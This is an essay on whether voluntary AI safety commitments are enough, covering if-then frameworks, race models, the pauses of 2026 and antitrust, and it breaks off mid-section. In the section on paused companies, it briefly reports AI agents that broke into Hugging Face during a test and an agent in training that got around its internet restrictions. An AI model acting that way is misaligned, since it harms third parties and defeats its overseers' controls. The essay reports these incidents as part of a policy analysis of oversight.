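# Beyond Voluntary AI Safety Commitments: The Case for Binding Regulation and International Coordination

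## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the claim that they are not enough

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public safety promise that a company makes without a law requiring it. Since 2023, the best-known frontier developers (companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have made several. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, protect the models from theft and, in the more ambitious cases, stop work if they cannot keep the danger within limits.

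Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct. Under binding regulation, the law sets the rules, and a public authority can check compliance and punish breaches. Much of the argument over AI policy since 2023 concerns whether self-regulation can substitute for binding regulation, or at least help prepare for it. Some of the firmest statements that it is no substitute come from people who designed and promoted the voluntary commitments.

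The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, reported in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties. By December, after frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, advocacy groups, technical experts and even industry leaders were urging the US Congress to step in, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

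### The main commitments

| Commitment | Date | Who made it | What they promised | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023 | Test models with inside and outside experts, share information on risks, protect unreleased models from theft, report capabilities and limits | None in the text |
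| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, each for itself | Apply stronger safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous capabilities | None from outside the company |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 organisations at first, others later | Publish a safety framework, define intolerable risk, refrain from building or releasing a model that would exceed it | None in the text |
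| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law; President Trump called it "morally binding" |

The companies intended their July 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The signatories of the 2026 accord said only that it may make sense to write its steps into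 law "over time", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The 2023 promises restrained AI companies only mildly. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Experts thought the companies already did most of what they were promising, according to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). No regulator was going to enforce the promises themselves, but *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that broke its word for deceptive business practices.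 The agency would be punishing only the deception, so a company that had made modest promises would face little risk.

The Seoul commitments went further because they included limits. In the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, each organisation promised to state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point. But each organisation sets its own threshold, with "input from trusted actors" (including its home government as appropriate), and judges for itself whether its model stays below it. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

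### One if-then commitment, worked through

The joint pledges are mostly general. The details are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks center on if-then commitments, which require safeguards Y to be in place if a model can do X.

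*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) follows one example from beginning to end. (Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) The danger in the example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it to kill, but such a model would make that expertise available to anyone with access.

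He defines a model as having the "tripwire capability" if its interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This hypothetical person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the field.

The next step, the test, is where most of the difficulty lies. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter, which would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacks the model. Developers have to use proxies instead. An expensive one gives volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless substitute. In another, a human expert takes the model's place and advises novices over a chat channel, so that testers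 can learn where the novices get stuck. The testers can then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The most common proxy in 2024 was also the cheapest, a set of chemistry and biology questions strictly easier than the real task.

Easy questions can only identify models that are too weak to replace an expert. A high score does not prove that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, since it may have memorised similar problems. Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, because a different prompt, further training or extra tools might reveal an ability the test missed.

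Because the evidence is so indirect, Karnofsky recommends that the developer leave a buffer by setting its capability threshold some way short of the tripwire. The threshold is the test result or ability that triggers the "then" part.

Once a model reaches the threshold, two safeguards apply. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are necessary because users can often "jailbreak" a model, or talk it out of its restrictions, and someone who holds the weights can remove the restrictions altogether. The developer can test the first safeguard with a "red team", a group that tries to break it.

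If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it must not deploy or even store the model until it can. In practice, it would have to pause development earlier, at the first warning signs, since there is little point in finishing a model it is not allowed to store.

Karnofsky compared this ideal with the three frameworks as they stood in September 2024. OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic's specified the security and misuse safeguards required at a described level of capability, and the company promised to pause if necessary. Google DeepMind's listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply to which capabilities. These documents change often. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies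 that published or updated a framework in 2025 alone.

In every version, someone has to decide what counts as a substantial chance, whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the safeguards are good enough, and in a voluntary framework the developer decides. Two of the three companies involved their boards in key decisions. Their policies also stated that they intended to commission external audits, which are checks by a body the developer does not control, but that intention is also a voluntary commitment.

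### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who supplied much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, defended them in public in October 2023, a month after Anthropic had adopted the first version of its own. He thought that good policies of this kind could reduce risk dramatically. In the same piece he explained why he did not regard them as a replacement for law. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

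1. Some developers will not adopt voluntary commitments.
2. Those that do adopt them are unlikely to face adequate oversight.
3. The public should demand more safety than developers are likely to choose, since even very good policies would leave a good deal of risk.
4. So if the risk is large, the most realistic approach is regulation and, eventually, international coordination.
5. The risk is in fact large enough, with some chance of a catastrophe surprisingly soon, that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once.

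Each of the opening premises points to a different remedy. If some developers have no safety framework, a law could require every developer to have one. If oversight is weak, the remedy is an inspector with access and powers. Neither helps much if developers set their standards too low, because the inspector would only be confirming compliance with lax standards, so someone other than the developers would have to write them.

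Step 4 is conditional, and a reader who thinks catastrophic risk is remote could accept every earlier step and still see no need for a law. How much this matters depends on the law. An if-then rule imposes little burden as long as the dangerous capability is absent, because developers have to run tests but don't have to adopt the expensive safeguards. Licensing, under which nobody may train or release a model without prior approval from an authority, causes delays whether or not the danger appears. Justifying it therefore requires a much firmer belief in step 5.

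People also disagree about whether promoting voluntary policies delays legislation. Christiano expected it to help, because policies in use would show legislators what is feasible, make serious precautions look legitimate and train the people a regulator would later need. He said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder, and admitted that he was no expert on policy. One critic replied that the companies had passed over established risk-management practice in favour of their own framework, and that a government that enforced it would create a perception of safety and give the industry influence over its own regulator. Neither had much evidence in 2023. Some voluntary practices have since become legal requirements in a few places, which fits Christiano's expectation, but nobody can say whether stronger laws would have come sooner if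 the companies had published nothing.

### What the promoters said the policies were for

The organisation that did most to spread the idea was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from September 2023, sets out five things that a good policy should contain:

- limits, the observations that would make further scaling unsafe
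- protections, the safeguards that current capabilities require
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warnings
- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can see whether the developer keeps to the policy and can criticise it

METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since the two groups could agree on what should happen if a dangerous capability appeared. It also saw the policies as a way to find out which tests and safeguards work before regulators made them compulsory.

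METR said plainly that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". The emphasis is partly a response to criticism, since METR revised the passage on 26 October 2023 after readers worried that it would seem to be offering the policies in place of regulation or an immediate global pause. Elsewhere on the same page, METR remarked in passing that it expected outsiders to want higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

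Both METR and Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer might continue past its own limits if less careful rivals were about to overtake it. METR's version adds that the developer must first have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and must say openly that its work is no longer safe. A promise with this exception binds a company only as long as its competitors are careful enough, which it cannot ensure on its own.

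Much like Christiano, Karnofsky concludes that voluntary commitments will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers "should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". Christiano thought that a competent state would act immediately. Karnofsky, a year later, still considered it too early to prescribe particular if-then commitments by law. He sketched a sequence in which companies experiment for a year or two, standards and outside audits follow, and regulation based on proven practice becomes possible perhaps two years out, around the end of 2026. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", since regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

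Anthropic argued for legislation in its 2024 piece *The case for targeted regulation*, calling responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation. To show the speed of progress, the company pointed to one test of real-world programming problems, on which the best score it cited had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent within a year. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in 2026.

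Anthropic wanted a law with three features. First, developers would have to publish a safety framework and the risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some mechanism for verifying that the statements were true. Second, because a company could meet that requirement by publishing a weak framework, the law should also give companies a reason to write effective ones. A regulator might name the threats that every framework must address and leave the details to the companies, or it might specify the standards itself; Anthropic did not choose between these options. Third, the rules should be simple, flexible and no more burdensome than the risk required. Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop if Congress acted too slowly, and noted that a federal law could preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter.

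Anthropic has an interest in a law modelled on a policy it already follows, because complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival with no policy. But the company also wrote that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company, including Anthropic, adhered to its own framework. That admission deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest.

### Three claims that travel together

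The claim that voluntary commitments are not enough can mean that AI needs some binding rules, that those rules should demand more than companies would choose for themselves, or that they must reach across borders. Anthropic's 2024 post argues for binding rules and leaves their strictness largely open, while Karnofsky and Christiano hold all three positions. Someone can consistently support the first position alone, by wanting a law that only requires every developer to publish a framework and follow it. Stricter rules do require a law, because companies will not volunteer for standards they would not choose.

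Whether AI needs binding rules depends largely on how developers behave. It matters whether any frontier developer operates without a safety framework, whether those that have one follow it even when that means giving up a product launch, and whether an outsider could tell. If every developer spent several years keeping promises that required sacrifices, and independent auditors confirmed it, that would be strong evidence against the need for a law. Promises that developers never had to sacrifice anything to keep are weak evidence either way. The more reliably courts and consumer agencies already punish broken promises, the less a new statute would add.

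Developers' record of keeping their promises has almost no bearing on how strict the rules should be. Even if every developer kept every promise, the remaining risk might exceed what the people exposed to it would accept, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would be an externality, falling on people other than those who decide. Setting the right level of strictness requires estimates of the risk that remains under full compliance, the risk an informed public would tolerate, and the downsides of stricter safeguards, including expense and delayed benefits. These estimates are much harder to obtain than evidence of broken promises, because the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened remains a matter of judgement, and competent people disagree widely about it.

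The case for international rules depends on where the leading AI developers are and how far ahead they are. The Seoul signatories included companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China, while all six signatories of the 2026 accord are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). If every developer able to build the most dangerous models were in one country and many years ahead of the rest, that country's law could provide most of the regulation needed. If the lead were only months, or if a foreign intelligence service could steal the model weights, strict national rules would gain little time unless other countries adopted similar ones. Other countries would then want a way to verify that each party keeps to the agreement. How well verification can work for AI depends partly on the technical question of what inspectors could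 see and measure.

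## How competition weakens voluntary restraint

METR and Karnofsky allowed for an escape clause because a careful company that stops may lose the lead to a careless one. A game with two companies shows when that worry is justified. It also shows that a small change in what the companies stand to gain can remove most of it.

### A game in which each company continues

Suppose two frontier developers must each decide whether to pause training until their safeguards are ready, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how much each company values each outcome by its own reckoning, including profit, influence and the danger of a catastrophe.

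| The company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Continue | 4 | 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 2 to each. Yet each does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Continuing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival continues. So both continue and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or misinformed. Promises that can be broken without penalty don't help, because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

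Continuing is worth 1 more than pausing whatever the rival does, so a fine above 1 for continuing makes pausing the better choice. With a fine of 1.5, a company whose rival pauses gets 2.5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, it gets 0.5 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Both companies therefore pause and get 3, and neither pays the fine.

Suppose the fine covers only one company. That company pauses and gets 1, while its rival continues and gets 4. The company that paused is worse off than it was without the law, when it got 2. A developer could therefore sincerely support a rule for the whole industry and oppose the same rule for itself alone.

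Reputation could in principle replace the fine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, such a benefit makes a difference only if it is worth more than 1 to the company that pauses. Nobody has measured it, and the evidence comes from an interested party. Amodei also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi criticises the strategy on this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic draws its rivals into a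 race for capability while also drawing them towards better safety practices.

### A game in which trust could be enough

Now suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to each company and continuing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a company that rushes ahead may well lose control of what it builds. The other numbers stay the same.

| The company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival continues |
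|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

Each company now does best by matching its rival. If a company believes its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 1, p would have to be above two thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about races between states, calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone cooperates or no one does.

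Talk alone may not convince each company that the other will pause. Even a company that intends to continue gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to announce that it is about to pause. Each company therefore needs some way to see what the other is doing, and if it has one, no fine is needed to make it pause.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a company would continue even if it could watch its rival pause in real time. Which game applies therefore determines whether inspectors are enough or penalties are also needed. A fine above 1 that covers both companies works in either game, so anyone unsure of the payoffs has a reason to favour a law, although it might prove more burdensome than necessary. The regulator would still need inspectors, because it cannot fine a company for continuing without knowing that it has.

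Companies may also have different payoffs. Suppose one has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and would pause if its rival did, while the rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma and will continue regardless. The first company knows this, so both continue. Fining only the rival for continuing is then enough to make both pause, since the first company will pause once it is sure the rival has to. Even if most developers would gladly pause together, a law may be necessary because of one that wouldn't.

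The payoffs depend largely on how much a company gains by winning and how much of the damage it would suffer itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also models states, has a variable for each, and the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. A company's share of the damage probably depends on the type of danger. If an AI system escaped control and killed everybody, the winner's staff and shareholders would die too, which makes the game more like a trust dilemma. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, nearly all of the harm would fall on outsiders, and the company could lose no more than it was worth. Continuing alone would then look better to the company than to society.

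A company's time horizon also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Against a safe rival, a company earns 2.4 per round from unsafe development and 1.0 from safe development. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 2.0 and 0.6. The company with the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100, and only then can the risk it has accumulated cause a setback. Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round but may be the worse choice over the whole race. A company that decides quarter by quarter could act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma while its leaders, thinking of the whole race, honestly describe a trust dilemma.

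### More teams, more enmity, more information

In both games, a company either pauses or continues. Real developers can cut precautions a little at a time, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that situation.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a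 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers reducing its own by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

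Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from further cuts equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ is the importance of skill, e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls as μ grows, because skimping on safety helps a team little when skill decides the race.

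With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risk than strong ones to make up for their weakness. With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the risk the leader takes depends on its capability margin Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, which isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/e without being overtaken, so it takes more risk when its lead is smaller.

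Setting μ = 1 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. But with private information and a high enough μ, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case, most of all when there are two teams with no information.

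In the model, ignorance about capability is always safest. This surprising result seems to count against the transparency that most AI policy proposals recommend, but the model does not include audits that reveal whether a rival is keeping its safeguards. The paper suggests that teams that trust one another could agree to be safer than they would be in the race.

The direction of the effects in this model is more believable than their size. None of the percentages is a forecast, since nobody has estimated μ or e for the AI industry. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out how real teams have fuzzy knowledge, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust to each other over time. LessWrong readers discussing the paper added that precautions may help a team build something that works at all, and that the model includes no government. The model also assumes a single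 race with a single winner, whereas companies have released one AI model after another for years and can learn from each other's accidents.

### What the companies wrote into their policies

Three documents explicitly refer to what rivals do. Of these, METR's 2023 document set the strictest conditions for using its escape clause. A developer that used the clause had to acknowledge the danger openly to its employees, board and the authorities, and was supposed to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

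When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a provision that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 provision.

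Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause development without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the behaviour of the leading team in the Armstrong model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. The rule is also awkward in an industry where leads are short, because the commitment to pause lapses when the race is closest and developers are most tempted to skimp on safety.

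These texts are good evidence that careful companies take the race seriously, since admitting it did little for their reputations. They are weaker evidence of how those companies will act, because a company that reserves the right to continue may still choose to stop, as two of them did in August 2026.

### The companies that paused anyway

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. Most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

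| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
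| OpenAI, after an incident on 20 September | All other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | No end date announced with the pause | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, made public in autumn 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic |

The details of the August pauses come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September pause came after an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

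It is uncertain whether OpenAI has resumed the work it suspended in September. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that on 22 November OpenAI published scores for its models up to GPT-6.2 and a newer internal one. This suggests that development had not stopped altogether, but the scores measure pretraining, which a model could have completed before the pause began or without using any tools.

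Two companies repeatedly paused alone, without any agreement, and one of them had dropped its promise to pause only six months earlier. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no company would pause alone, so that model must be partly wrong, at least for pauses of this size.

Part of the explanation is that the delays were short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei defends the length of Anthropic's latest delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point, but a gap of a few months also means that a company can stop for six weeks without necessarily losing its place. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, and no frontier developer has attempted one.

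Incidents also help explain why developers pause. Once its agents have attacked an outside company, a developer that carries on as before risks lawsuits, angry customers and a worse attack, so pausing can be in its own interest even without a regulator. This fits OpenAI's pauses well but Anthropic's delay of pretraining less well, since Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, lay behind it. He said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. If his account is right, the delay is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will give up time without being forced to.

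Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay deserves so much credit. The blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share offering. While the training run was delayed, Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. As the blog admits, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but disclosing the delay doesn't make it expensive. The prospectus also stated, according to thezvi, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

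Competition does not rule out voluntary restraint. The episodes of 2026 are consistent with companies being willing to pause for some weeks to fix a problem, but they provide very little evidence of what happens when the fix takes longer than a company's lead over its competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that broader interventions were required. He explained that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. In the next paragraph, he denied that greatly accelerating such research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

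### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei proposed a way out on 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models and let outsiders confirm it, while training continued. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
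2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would give companies a way to check each other's restraint, which a trust dilemma lacks. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). People working inside a company can notice things that outsiders cannot see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* observes that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access immediately, whatever others did, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Outside checks are needed to establish whether the access has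 matched the promise, but it was a good first step because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind.

Limits on the pace are harder because they put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals cheat, and Amodei didn't rely on goodwill for them. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulation of all American frontier companies would be the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set standards among themselves in the meantime. In his second essay, on 30 November, he outlined federal legislation that would include limits on pace.

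The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly backed the September essay in general terms. Their support is encouraging, but it commits them to nothing. In both games every company gains when its rivals slow down, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies themselves will do. ABC News also listed several obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, President Trump's opposition, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public. OpenAI had postponed its offering, saying it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

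On 22 November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers would also adopt common tests and check each other's safety claims, as Stanciuc reports.

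OpenAI published its own scores first. On a logarithmic scale, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. OpenAI therefore gave up more than it would have by praising someone else's essay. Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for one of its models, measured on OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's AI chief pointed out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that scores from different laboratories are not generally comparable.

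In the Armstrong model, publishing such scores can lower or raise the risk of disaster. Each developer already knows its own capability, so publication moves the industry from private to public information. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, that lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. With stronger enmity it can raise the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. Publishing scores is safest if limits soon follow, but Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The proposal also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes. It includes no penalty either. The proposal could work between companies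 that are all in a trust dilemma, but it would not restrain a single rival that would rather continue whatever the others do. For that case, Pachocki's September essay called for governments to turn commitments like the companies' safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars".

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors and is meant to prevent agreements like one to hold back better products. A developer may slow down on its own, but it faces legal risk if it does so on the understanding that its rivals will too, which is the understanding companies need in a trust dilemma.

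Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver to let competing frontier laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman thought OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation. He is right about many safety measures, since each company can decide on its own to let in evaluators, publish its scores or delay a training run. But a promise to stay below a common limit for as long as the others do is an agreement between competitors, even if the motive is good.

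Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could be seen as "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out. The American Conservative goes further and predicts a cartel in which rules that only rich, established companies can afford to follow would stifle newcomers.

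The suspicion is reasonable. In the table for the prisoner's dilemma, a joint pause gives each company 3 instead of 2. The extra 1 might be the value of avoiding a catastrophe, or it might just as well be the money each company saves by not spending billions on its next model, while customers go without a model they would have liked to use. The companies' behaviour would look the same in both cases, so anyone who grants an exemption has to find out what the companies are doing with the time, and whether the limits bind the leaders or mainly keep challengers from catching up.

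A law that set the same limit for every frontier developer would avoid the problem of collusion, since developers would not have to agree on anything with their rivals. It would not resolve Ferguson's other worry, because companies can lobby for a law that suits them as easily as for an exemption. How serious this problem is depends on whom the law burdens. A limit that applies only at the frontier burdens the companies already there, while costly paperwork for every developer falls hardest on the small ones.

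## Whether AI companies have kept their promises, and who can check

Outsiders struggle to check whether AI companies have kept their safety promises because most of the evidence is inside the companies. The best measurement so far had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. A company that wants to know whether its rivals have paused faces much the same problem.

### Scoring the White House commitments

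Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They answered yes or no on every indicator for 16 companies, the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They answered yes only if the company had published enough documentation by 31 December 2024 to show it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

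The average company earned 52 percent of the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. An early version of the paper, which puts the average at 53 percent, also compares companies by when they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments required.

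If they are right, a good score is weak evidence that the promise changed what a company did, because the company gets the same points for things it would have done anyway.

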